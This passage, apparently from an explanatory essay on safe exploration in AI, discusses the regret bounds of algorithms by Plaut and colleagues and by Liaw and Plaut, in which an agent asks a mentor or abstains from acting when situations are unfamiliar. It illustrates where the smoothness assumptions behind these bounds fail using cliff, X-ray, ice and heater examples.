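T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall to 1 per cent after 100 million steps when n = 1, and after 10⁴⁴ steps when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected in advance could help, because the agent would not have to ask questions across the whole space.

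### Cliff edges

Local generalisation is most doubtful where a small difference separates safety from disaster. A step forward is harmless a metre from a cliff but fatal at the edge. If the mentor walks to within a centimetre of the edge before stopping, the risk of copying the mentor's previous step jumps from 0 to 1 within a centimetre, so L must be at least 100 per metre. The bound on regret grows in proportion to L. With n = 1, if L is a hundred times larger, the agent needs 100 million times as many steps for the same guarantee.

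A more cautious mentor makes the condition easier to meet. If the mentor always stops two metres short, the nearest place where the agent has seen a step forward is two metres from the edge, and an L of 0.5 per metre is enough. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on the mentor's habits, and people who keep their distance from danger are better teachers for this kind of agent than experts who know exactly how far they can go.

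Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example. A spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, the assumption may fail for a description that treats size as a single number. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent does not need to know the description or L, only how far the present situation is from earlier ones. This is true, but the distance measure must then reflect where the risk jumps, and somebody has to supply that knowledge of the danger before the agent acts, just as with a prior. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody knows how to build one.

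The method fails completely when nothing in the description reflects the danger, as with the tenant's blocked flue. The distance to earlier nights is then close to zero, so an agent that had often seen its mentor light the heater would light it without asking.

### A mentor outside the class

The mentor's policy must also belong to a class the agent knows, so the agent still needs a grain of truth, but about the mentor instead of the world. Suppose the agent's class contains only rules about ice thickness, but the mentor also avoids ice without snow on it, because bare patches can mean there is a warm spring underneath. Every rule in the class then disagrees with the mentor on thick, bare ice.

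The check on distance is now the agent's only defence. If the description of a situation includes snow cover, bare ice is far from every situation in which the mentor has crossed, and the agent asks the mentor. If the description includes only thickness, the agent detects nothing unusual and drives on.

The theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee even in the better case. It limits the total damage to L times the distance threshold times the number of wrong proposals. With n = 1 and 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.01. If the agent's rules are wrong on a tenth of the steps and L is 1, the limit is 1,000 · 0.01 = 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Each mistake still adds at most 0.01 to the total, so a class that is rarely wrong does limited harm.

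### Declining to act

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that has no mentor but can safely abstain. At each step, it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works in one thoroughly familiar situation, and that the average reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. It learns about this reward only by committing.

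Without some caution, an agent can incur infinite expected regret from a single step. This can happen if the agent commits to an action on its first step regardless of the situation, and situations vary so widely that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once commit in this way.

Caution cannot always help, though. Suppose the agent has T steps and every situation lies at distance T from the familiar one. In one world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it gives a reward of 1 − L·T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the second. As in Kosoy's pair of environments, the agent must therefore expect to lose about 500 or more in at least one of the two worlds, so no agent can guarantee regret that grows more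 slowly than T. This happens because nothing the agent could safely try is close enough to be informative.

For situations drawn independently from any one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut do obtain sublinear regret. Their agent draws a boundary at distance ln T and always abstains beyond it. It divides the space inside into small cubes, and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there does harm on average. The regret is at most of the order of

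(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For a million steps the boundary lies at about 14, so a mistake inside it costs about 14·L at most, and the agent can afford a number of those. The last term is the price of staying out of everything beyond. If the chance of a situation at distance R or more is 1/R, the agent abstains on about 7 per cent of a million steps, even in a world where committing would have been safe every time.

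A longer life makes this agent bolder, because the boundary moves outwards as T grows. Liaw and Plaut explain that in their model, any loss becomes small if the agent lives long enough to make up for it. An agent that multiplies together its chances of survival has to become more careful over a longer life, because one catastrophe ends its life. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future work should use states the agent cannot escape. Their agent also depends on knowing L and on inaction being safe. Inaction can be dangerous, as when a tenant leaves the heater off on a freezing night.
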